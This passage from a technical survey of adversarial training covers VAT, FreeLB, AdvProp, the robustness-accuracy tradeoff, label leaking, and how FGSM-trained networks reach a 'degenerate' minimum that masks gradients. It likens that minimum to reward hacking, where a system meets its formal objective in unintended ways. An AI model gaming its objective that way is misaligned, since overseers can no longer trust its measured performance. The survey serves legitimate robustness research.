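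### Training without labels

If adversarial training works best for models that overfit, it should be most useful when labelled data is scarce. FGSM can't use unlabelled images because it needs the correct label to compute the loss. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues removed this requirement with virtual adversarial training (VAT), which replaces the correct label with the model's current prediction.

VAT looks for the small change to an image that most alters the model's prediction, whatever that prediction is. It measures the difference between the two predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. Training minimizes the ordinary loss on the labelled images plus the average divergence over all images, labelled or not.

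To find this change, VAT takes a tiny random step away from the clean image, computes the gradient of the divergence at that point, and scales the result to the maximum allowed length. The random step is needed because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero. Repeating the procedure two or four times did not improve accuracy. VAT takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training, and only the maximum length needed tuning in the experiments.

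| Data | Labelled images | Error with random changes | Error with VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |

In the rows with fewer labels, the networks also trained on the unlabelled images. Choosing the worst direction instead of a random one matters far more in those rows. It reduces the number of misclassified MNIST digits by 20 with all the labels and by 545 with 100 labels. The two CIFAR-10 rows use different networks, so only the comparison within each row is fair.

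Combining VAT with ordinary data augmentation reduced error further. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, shifting and mirroring the images lowered the error of a larger VAT-trained network from 14.18% to 11.36%. VAT did not make up for a weaker network, however. With all 50,000 labels, it reduced the larger network's error from 6.67% to 5.81%, while a 190-layer DenseNet, a newer design, had already reached 3.46%.

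### Altering word embeddings

Words can't be shifted by a small amount as pixels can, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, altered word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words. An altered embedding generally matches no real word, so an attacker could not supply one. They therefore proposed the method only as a regularizer, not as a defense against attack.

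Like the maxout networks with altered hidden layers, a network can avoid the effect of this kind of training by making its embeddings very large. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance. They then trained a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using 25,000 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones.

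| Training method | Test error on IMDB |
|---|---|
| Dropout on the embeddings only | 7.39% |
| Random changes, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random changes, all reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial changes, labelled reviews | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial changes, all reviews | 5.91% |

The best result avoids about 370 errors on the 25,000 test reviews, and here adversarial changes clearly beat random ones. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reports similar error rates for a separate implementation, 6.12% with adversarial training and 5.69% with virtual adversarial training. After ordinary training, the embedding of "bad" was the third-closest to that of "good", because the two words appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training it was the nineteenth-closest, since this training no longer let a small change to an embedding reverse a review's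 meaning.

VAT raised the error on one dataset, short snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, from 17.9% to 19.1%, although adversarial training on the labelled snippets reduced it to 16.8%. The training data had fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets and almost eight million unlabelled reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on the unlabelled text had overwhelmed the loss on the labelled text, so that the model learned to make stable predictions instead of correct ones.

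*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to large pretrained language models while adapting them to specific tasks. The method alters the embeddings in several gradient steps. Each step already computes most of what is needed for the gradient with respect to the weights, so FreeLB collects that gradient at every step and updates the weights once with the average. The model learns from every intermediate alteration as well as the final one, with about the same computation as ordinary multi-step adversarial training.

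On GLUE, a benchmark that averages scores over several language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The gains did not rise or fall steadily with the amount of training data. For BERT-base, the score rose by 2.4 points on a grammar task with 8,500 examples and by 1.1 on an inference task with 393,000, but fell by 0.8 on a paraphrase task with 3,700.

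Teams still use FreeLB, although the computation it needs is a drawback. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on separating formal logic from content, reports a test in which FreeLB and a simpler penalty on inconsistent predictions both scored 57.53. When the team moved to a larger model, it dropped FreeLB because the simpler penalty needed less computation.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary text. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) reports that it reduced clean accuracy by roughly 1–2% and lengthened training by 25–40%. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024), clean accuracy on three text datasets stayed almost constant when the budget, which limits the size of the alterations, was between 0.1 and 0.4, then fell as the budget rose to 1.0.

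### Separate statistics for clean and altered images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, offered a different explanation for the loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Most modern image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales each feature by its mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and altered images produce different means and variances, so the statistics of a mixed batch fit neither. The 2014 maxout experiments did not have this problem because they used small networks without batch normalization.

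AdvProp keeps separate normalization statistics for clean and adversarial images but trains the same convolutional weights on both. Each training step generates adversarial images from a clean batch using the adversarial statistics, computes the loss on each batch with its own statistics, and updates the weights to reduce the total loss. The adversarial statistics are not needed after training, so the finished network is the same size as an ordinary one.

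The table gives accuracy on clean ImageNet images when the training attack takes five steps with an ε of 4/255. The ResNets are a standard family of convolutional networks, and EfficientNet-B7 is the largest of a newer family that starts at B0.

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed training, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
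| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

For ResNet-50, using separate normalization statistics for clean and adversarial images turned a loss of 3.2 points into a gain of 0.4. This weakens the 2016 explanation that adversarial images reduced accuracy by regularizing the network, because accuracy no longer fell even though training still included them. At least for these networks, much of the loss came from normalizing the two kinds of image together. Kurakin and colleagues had also used batch normalization, and had deliberately put both kinds in the same batch.

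The effect of adversarial training still depended on the network's capacity. Ordinary mixed training improved EfficientNet-B7, and separate batch-normalization statistics added only 0.1 points. The small EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.6% with a one-step attack and an ε of 1/255, but only 77.1% with the five-step attack, slightly below the 77.3% it reached without adversarial examples. B7 did best with the strongest of the four attacks. Xie and colleagues reported results at the best attack strength for each network, which makes the method look slightly better, but every strength they tried improved B7 by at least half a point.

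The gains were larger on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that are hard for classifiers, B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. With a five-step attack, however, each training step took about seven forward and backward passes instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) aimed to reduce this computation while keeping the benefits.

### The price of strong robustness

All these methods treat adversarial examples as extra training data. Training for robustness usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss by comparing each of 186 models from RobustBench with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack.

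| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean gap in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, max norm, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| ImageNet, max norm, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |

Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. For about half the models, nobody had published the accuracy of the exact counterpart, so Bunzel used a similar network. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and changes the other gaps by half a point or less. On ImageNet, the robust models' average clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, partly because of newer architectures.

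*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. In its example, each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. Each input also has many weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted slightly, by η, towards the label.

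Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that mean to 0.03 in the wrong direction, which makes the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can barely affect the strong feature, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

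The proof shows that any classifier for this problem that is at least 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under this attack. More data does not help, because the weak features do predict the label and are easy to alter. It is not known how closely real images resemble this example. People recognize most photographs despite small changes, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust, but Tsipras and colleagues point out that current models may still owe some of their accuracy to fragile features. In linear classifiers of MNIST digits, adding less predictive pixels to the input raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the theory predicts.

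### How adversarial training can both help and hurt

Data size is one reason the findings differ. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on varying numbers of images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy, even when the batches also contained clean images. A network trained on little data may pick up accidental patterns, and making it less sensitive to small changes removes some of them. With plenty of data, more of the patterns it learns are useful, so suppressing them lowers accuracy. The 2014 network's clean accuracy improved even with all 60,000 MNIST digits, probably because the network could not use the layout of the pixels and was still overfitting.

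The effect on accuracy also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. In the example with 10,000 weak features, an attacker limited to 0.005 lowers their average only from 0.03 to 0.025. The accurate classifier is still right about 99.4% of the time, so robustness to that attacker requires almost no loss of accuracy. Most AdvProp results used an ε of at most 4/255, whereas the 2016 ImageNet training drew ε from a range up to 16/255.

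Whether a budget is large depends on the data. The 2014 budget of 0.25 is eight times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, yet training with it improved accuracy because MNIST digits of different classes are so far apart. Photographs carry useful information in much fainter patterns. A budget of 8/255 is also large enough to see. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted more than 80% of images altered by that much.

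The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the norm used to limit the attack. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) finds, in a simplified mathematical setting, that training against an L2-limited attacker improves accuracy on clean data, while the effect under the max norm depends in a more complicated way on the size of the perturbation allowed. The L2 result is consistent with the lower MNIST error that Miyato, Maeda and colleagues found with an L2 limit.

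The remaining factor is how much of the training is adversarial. When Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 only on images altered by a five-step attack, its clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. Fine-tuning the network on clean images afterwards recovered all but 0.2 points of the loss. This remedy is usually unsuitable when the goal is robustness, because the network needs to keep its response to altered images.

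Some of the loss may still be avoidable. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and identified the images that it misclassified after a change of less than 0.8/255. Weakening the alterations to these images during training hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable small alteration raised its clean accuracy. Weakening the alterations to the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on images already close to the decision boundary therefore seem to lower accuracy while providing little protection.

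## How much of the reported robustness survived stronger attacks?

Almost none of the reported robustness survived on photographs. Networks trained on one-step adversarial examples kept most of their accuracy under one-step attacks but lost nearly all of it when the attacker took more steps. Part of the gain held up on MNIST, where resisting small changes is unusually easy. Nobody seems to have published an iterative attack on the 2014 network, so we have to estimate its real resistance from similar networks.

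### What the 2014 paper measured

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained maxout network with the same method they had used in training, FGSM with an ε of 0.25. It misclassified 17.9% of the altered digits, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained normally. They called the trained network "somewhat resistant", a fair description given that 17.9% is still more than 20 times its error rate on unaltered digits. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was also high, at 81.4%, compared with 97.6% for the undefended network.

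Goodfellow and colleagues also ran transfer attacks in both directions. Examples computed on the undefended network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, and examples computed on the adversarially trained network caused an error rate of 40.9% on the undefended one. They took the difference as a sign that the adversarially trained network was more robust.

With hindsight, the 19.6% error on transferred examples was a sign that the white-box attack was too weak, because that attack caused an error of only 17.9%. A white-box attacker can do anything a transfer attacker can, including training a substitute network and using its examples. If transferred examples within the same perturbation limit cause more errors, the white-box attack must have missed some adversarial examples. The gap of 1.7 percentage points is 170 digits, about three times its standard error, so it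 is unlikely to be chance. An attacker who tried both attacks on every digit would have caused an error of at least 19.6%, and as much as 37.5% if the two attacks had fooled entirely different digits.

A common cause of this pattern is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing towards adversarial examples that still exist. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) cited the 2014 figures as an early hint that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to transfer attacks.

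### One step against twenty on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first large test of one-step adversarial training against iterative attacks in 2016. They attacked the Inception v3 network that had lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet after training on batches in which half the images were adversarial. The training attack took one step towards the least likely label, and each adversarial image counted 0.3 times as much in the loss as a clean one.

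In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio drew ε at random for each training image, from 0 to 16 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values, because networks trained with a single ε became robust only to that value. A network that resists changes of exactly 16 but not of 8 is not robust to a budget of 16, because that budget includes every smaller change.

The harder test used two iterative attacks, which both moved each pixel by 1 per step and took 20 steps for an ε of 16. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM, and the iterative least-likely method repeats the attack used in training. The table gives accuracy on the attacked images. On the original images, both networks were about 78% accurate.

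| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least-likely label | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least-likely label | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least-likely label | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least-likely label | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
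| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At an ε of 16, adversarial training raised accuracy by 44.4 points under the one-step attack but by only 0.8 points under its iterative version. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every ε. The largest gain against any iterative attack was 5.8 points, at the smallest ε.

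The one-step results alone also show that the attack missed more damaging changes at larger ε. The trained network's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 74.5% as ε grew from 2 to 8. Accuracy under the worst allowed change cannot rise with ε, because a larger ε still allows every smaller change.

Kurakin and colleagues reported that one-step training did not protect against iterative attacks. They also tried training on iterative examples, but the network gained no robustness and lost a significant amount of accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger networks might be needed.

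### Label leaking

In the same study, Kurakin and colleagues found a more specific flaw in FGSM as a test of robustness. A network they trained with FGSM correctly classified 88.7% of the images altered by FGSM at an ε of 8, but only 76.6% of the clean ones. The attack had therefore turned wrong classifications into correct ones for at least 12.1% of the images, or about 6,000 of the 50,000 in the validation set. A competent attacker would have left those images unchanged.

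Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label. The pattern is simple and predictable, and a network trained on such images can learn to read the label from it. They counted a label as leaked when the network classified an image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but wrongly after a corresponding attack that did not.

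Two observations support this explanation. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. For example, a network trained and tested with the least-likely method scored 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on altered images. The effect also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied and harder to recognize.

Another comparison, from earlier in training, suggests that leaking can account for much of an FGSM-trained network's score. After 90,000 steps, a network trained on ordinary FGSM images was 85.3% accurate under FGSM at an ε of 8. A network whose training attack used its own predicted label instead of the true one was 40.9% accurate under the same test, barely above the 37.9% of a network with no adversarial training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of leaking, because the predicted label is often wrong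 on ImageNet, especially early in training, and a wrong label also weakens the training attack.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM and the true label. Using the predicted label instead avoids the leak, but the attack still takes only one step, which their own results with iterative attacks had shown to be inadequate.

### Was the 17.9% figure real?

Kurakin and colleagues, including Goodfellow, re-examined the 2014 MNIST classifier and found that it leaked labels too. The leak was largest at an ε of 0.3, where it affected 79 of the 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed it earlier because the network still made more mistakes on altered digits than on clean ones at all seven values of ε they listed, from 0.05 to 0.5.

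Leaking therefore explains little of the 2014 result. Even if all 79 digits had also leaked at an ε of 0.25, counting them as mistakes would raise the error only from 17.9% to about 18.7%. But this check compares one-step attacks with each other, so it doesn't show what an iterative attack would have found. Kurakin and colleagues reported no iterative attack on this network.

The closest match to the 2014 network is one that Tramèr and colleagues trained on MNIST. It was also fully connected, with four hidden layers of 300 ReLU units and dropout, and it was trained on both clean and FGSM images. Its ε was 0.3, and the training attack used predicted labels to avoid label leaking. Adversarial training cut its FGSM error from 92.4% to 25.5%. Examples transferred from another network produced an error of 32.1%, again more than the white-box attack. When the attacker took a small random step before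 computing the single gradient, the error rose to 47.5%, nearly double the FGSM error, compared with 95.4% for the undefended version.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 20-layer convolutional network on MNIST with the 2016 method and attacked it with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 94.5% under FGSM and 60.2% under the basic iterative method, while an ordinarily trained network scored 10.3% and 0.0%. They also ran the slower Carlini and Wagner attack on 100 digits, and it found no adversarial example within the budget for 46 of them.

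Both networks differ from the 2014 one in using a slightly larger ε and having no maxout units. Together, though, their results suggest that the 2014 network's true error was well above 17.9%, perhaps at least double, but still below the undefended network's 89.4%.

### Training against a stronger attack

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the clearest test of FGSM training. It started from the min-max objective, which minimizes the average over images of the largest loss that any allowed change can produce, and treated each attack as a way of approximating that largest loss. If the largest loss for an image is small, no attack limited to allowed changes can produce a high loss. FGSM training uses the loss at a single point in place of the largest loss, so a low training loss guarantees only that the loss is low at that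 point.

*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) and *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) had already stated this objective for deep networks. Both groups considered the inner maximum too hard to compute and replaced the loss or the network's output with a linear approximation, which leads back to one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues instead used PGD, starting from a random point within the perturbation budget.

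"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether projected gradient descent (PGD) came close to the maximum loss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points with nearly the same loss and no outliers. This is good evidence that another gradient-based attack would not do much better, although it cannot rule out a rare point with a much higher loss.

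They then trained networks on ordinary, FGSM and PGD images and attacked each network with both methods. These are the accuracies of the larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks, with an ε of 8/255.

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

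The FGSM-trained network classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered images correctly, more than it managed on clean ones, so someone who tested only with FGSM would have picked it. Under PGD, it got every image wrong and did worse than the undefended network. The smaller network's accuracy also fell, from 90.9% under FGSM to 0.0% under PGD.

Mądry and colleagues also trained a series of small convolutional networks on MNIST with an ε of 0.3. They concluded for both datasets that training with FGSM at a large ε gives no robustness to PGD. They attributed this to label leaking, which explains why the FGSM score is too high but not why the network remains vulnerable to PGD.

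Na and colleagues' MNIST network, which kept 60.2% of its accuracy under an iterative attack, does not fit this conclusion neatly. Its training attack did not use the true label, and its batches also contained clean images, whereas Mądry and colleagues describe replacing every training image with its FGSM version. Either difference could have affected the result, as could the network's design. One-step training on MNIST seems to have been unreliable rather than uniformly bad.

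Mądry and colleagues found FGSM a reasonable training attack when the perturbation budget ε is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples. The 2014 budget was 0.25, close to the 0.3 at which their FGSM training failed on MNIST.

### Attackers without access to the network

Kurakin and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples that fooled one ordinary Inception v3 also fooled a second copy with a different random initialization. The rate was 56% for FGSM examples but only 13% for iterative least-likely ones. They concluded that a network vulnerable to iterative attacks might still be fairly safe from an attacker who could not see its weights.

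That measurement covered only ordinarily trained networks, but the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues included transfers between adversarially trained ones. The larger FGSM-trained network kept 56.5% accuracy on PGD examples made from an undefended network. The same examples reduced an independent undefended copy to 0.0%, so FGSM training had given real protection against this attack. But PGD examples made from a second FGSM-trained network reduced the first network's accuracy to 0.0%, as in the white-box attack.

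Na and colleagues saw a milder version of this on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 16/255. Their one-step-trained network had 55.8% accuracy on iterative examples from an undefended network, but 28.5% on examples from another one-step-trained network. An attacker who knows the defence can train a copy with it and use examples from that copy to attack the original, so the protection depends on keeping the training method secret.

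### Why MNIST makes robustness look easy

PGD training worked much better on MNIST than on photographs. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers using 40 PGD steps and an ε of 0.3. It correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 95.6% of digits perturbed with FGSM. Accuracy fell gradually as they added PGD steps and random restarts, reaching 89.3% under their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. FGSM therefore caused fewer than half as many errors as the strongest attack, even on a network with real robustness. No transfer attack brought accuracy below 95.4%, so here the strongest white-box attack did more damage than any transfer attack, as expected.

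Part of this success comes from the digits themselves. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a classifier first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, an attacker with an ε of 0.3 can change the rounded value of only those middle pixels, about 47 of the 784. When Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding to a network with no adversarial training, its error under a white-box iterative attack was at most 11.4%, compared with 10.7% for the PGD-trained network under its strongest attack.

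A step from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient attacks on such a network can easily fail even if it is not robust. But the 6% limit does not depend on any attack, and it applies even more strongly at the 2014 budget of 0.25. Photographs have no comparable shortcut, because their pixels take many intermediate values that carry information.

Mądry and colleagues found that their PGD-trained network had learned something similar. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each had a single nonzero weight, so the layer output three copies of the image, each with the values below some threshold set to zero. The researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image. The filters ignored faint pixels but passed on changes to bright ones. Rounding removes those changes, which may be why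 it worked and the hand-built version did not.

This kind of robustness is also narrow. Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before running the iterative attack. Accuracy fell to 65% for both the rounding network and the PGD-trained one, although both misclassified fewer than 5% of rotated digits that had not been attacked. When they also flipped five random pixels, accuracy fell below 50%.

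Mądry and colleagues reported that their PGD-trained MNIST network also resisted large changes in the L2 norm, which it had not trained on. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) tested that kind of network with an attack that does not follow the gradient of the loss, and found it only slightly less vulnerable in the L2 norm than an ordinarily trained network. The network's max-norm results held up, but its reported gain in L2 robustness was mostly an artefact of the gradient-based attacks used to measure it.

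### A result that could not be right

Some robustness claims fail without any new experiment. Shaham and colleagues trained on one-step examples and tested resistance in two ways. They first collected 1,203 altered digits that fooled an ordinary network, and their best retrained network classified 79.96% of them correctly. This was a weak test because the attacker had prepared the digits before the defence existed. They then computed new examples on each retrained network, but only with FGSM.

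According to Mądry and colleagues, the second test gave an accuracy of 70% at an ε of 0.7. But when ε is above 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel of every digit the same mid-grey. All the digits then look identical, so any classifier must give them the same label and will be right on only about one in ten. This attack needs no gradient and no knowledge of the network, yet it would have cut accuracy about 60 points further than FGSM did.

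### Fine-tuning on FGSM images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised a related concern in 2015, before the ImageNet study. In the fine-tuning experiment where DeepFool images lowered clean error, they also trained a version of each of the four networks on FGSM images, setting ε to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the data. They measured robustness as the average size of the smallest change DeepFool needed to fool the network, relative to the size of the image.

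Training on DeepFool images raised this measure by about 50% for the MNIST networks and about 40% for the better of the two CIFAR-10 networks. Training on FGSM images could lower it, and raised the clean error of all four networks, in one case from 1% to 4.4% and in another from 11.5% to 21.2%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. suspected that the FGSM changes used in training were too big. In the max norm, these were about two to three times the size of DeepFool's. To test this, they trained a network on DeepFool changes enlarged two and three times, and its robustness fell. They noted that changes of that size can turn one digit into another, such as a 1 into a 7, while the training label stays the same.

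In a further experiment, the DeepFool paper fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with a much lower learning rate, then measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM exaggerated the improvement and missed a drop in robustness after the first extra epoch, which DeepFool detected.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about the 2014 method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pointed out that Goodfellow and colleagues had used a modified loss throughout training, whereas their own experiments only fine-tuned existing networks. They also fine-tuned on FGSM images fixed in advance, without clean images, and measured robustness in the L2 norm, although FGSM works within a max-norm budget. Their finding that FGSM exaggerates robustness carries over to the 2014 method better than their finding about training, because the exaggeration came from using FGSM as the test.

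### What happened to each reported gain

The table gives accuracy instead of error throughout, with the undefended network first wherever there are two figures.

| Network and training | First test | Harder test | Fate of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues: maxout, FGSM, MNIST, ε = 0.25 | FGSM: 10.6% to 82.1% | Transferred FGSM: 80.4% | Uncertain, with no published iterative attack |
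| Tramèr and colleagues: fully connected, FGSM, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM: 7.6% to 74.5% | FGSM after a random step: 4.6% to 52.5% | Partly held |
| Na and colleagues: convolutional, one-step, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM: 10.3% to 94.5% | Basic iterative: 0.0% to 60.2% | Partly held |
| Shaham and colleagues: one-step, MNIST, ε = 0.7 | FGSM: 70% | Uniform grey image: about 10% | Impossible |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues: fine-tuned on FGSM, CIFAR-10 | FGSM: robustness rose | DeepFool: smaller rise, after an initial fall | Exaggerated |
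| Kurakin and colleagues: least-likely label, ImageNet, ε = 16/255 | One step: 29.5% to 73.9% | Iterative: 0.7% to 1.5% | Lost |
| Kurakin and colleagues: FGSM, ImageNet, ε = 8/255 | FGSM: 88.7%, above the clean 76.6% | Attacks without the true label: excess disappeared | Inflated by label leaking |
| Mądry and colleagues: FGSM, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | FGSM: 32.7% to 95.1% | PGD: 3.5% to 0.0% | Lost |
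| Mądry and colleagues: PGD, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | FGSM: 32.7% to 56.1% | PGD: 3.5% to 45.8% | Held |
| Mądry and colleagues: PGD, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM: 6.4% to 95.6% | PGD with restarts: 89.3% | Held in the max norm, mostly lost in the L2 norm |

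## How does a network learn to defeat the attack without becoming robust?

One-step adversarial training can succeed by making the training attack weaker instead of making the network more robust. Tramèr and colleagues traced this problem to the training objective, which a network can satisfy in either way. Label leaking alone does not explain the problem.

### Two solutions with the same training loss

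FGSM training lowers the loss only at the one altered image that FGSM computes from the gradient at the clean image. A network can achieve this by having a low loss everywhere within the perturbation budget. It can also have a high loss somewhere within the budget, as long as its gradient at the clean image points FGSM to an image where the loss is low. Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a "degenerate global minimum". For a flexible enough network, it minimizes the FGSM objective just as well as real robustness does.

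The degenerate solution exists because the weights determine both the loss on the altered image and the input gradient used to choose the alteration. Training on random noise avoids this problem because the weights don't affect the noise. Tramèr and colleagues relate the effect to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

An image with a single pixel shows how this works. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and the loss follows straight lines between these points:

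| Change to the pixel | −0.3 | −0.02 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 3 |

Near the clean image, the loss rises by 0.02 over a distance of 0.02 to the left, a slope of 1. The linear approximation predicts that a full step of 0.3 to the left will raise the loss from 0.10 to 0.40. FGSM takes this step to −0.3, where the loss is still 0.10 and the network gives the correct label a probability of about 90%. At +0.3, which FGSM does not evaluate, that probability is about 5%.

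The attack has not raised the loss, so the penalty in the mixed objective is zero. A network with a loss of 0.10 everywhere within the budget would have the same training loss.

Taking a random step first can expose the weakness. At both +0.15 and −0.15, the loss increases to the right, so a gradient step of 0.15 moves right from either point. From +0.15 it reaches +0.3, where the loss is 3, but from −0.15 it only returns to the clean image. The random step therefore works half the time in this example. An iterative attack that starts at the clean image and takes steps of 0.01 gets stuck at −0.02, where the loss is 0.12. This is one reason to start PGD at a random point and restart it several times.

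Training can reach the degenerate solution without being directed toward it. While the slope at the clean image points left, training keeps lowering the loss at −0.3 and affects the loss at +0.3 only indirectly, through training on other images. A bump only 0.02 wide determines which end of the budget is used in training.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that such solutions exist, but that does not prove that training tends to find them. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, tracked a wide residual network as it trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD examples produced similar losses, but by 60,000 the loss on PGD examples was far higher. The network's outputs on FGSM and iterative examples of the same image began to diverge after about 8,000 updates, whereas in a PGD-trained network they stayed close throughout. FGSM was therefore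 a reasonable attack to train with only in the early updates.

### Measurements on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step examples. They also trained a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way. For 1,000 test images, they divided the loss that the one-step attack reached by the highest loss that an iterative attack found. This "approximation ratio" averaged 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 17% to 8% with adversarial training.

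The paper says that the attack gets "within 19%" of the best loss. This figure must be the share of the best loss that the attack reached, rather than the shortfall, because the paper treats the fall to 7% as a deterioration. Even on an ordinary network, then, one step reached less than a fifth of the loss that several steps did. The true shares may be lower still, since the iterative attack can also miss the maximum.

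The average norm of the loss gradient rose from 0.10 in the ordinary Inception v3 to 0.17 in the adversarially trained one, so the loss had become steeper at the clean image. This rules out the possibility that the attack was weak because the loss had become flat around each image, which would be real robustness. As in the one-pixel example, the steepness did not extend far, and plots of the loss show sharp curvature very close to the image.

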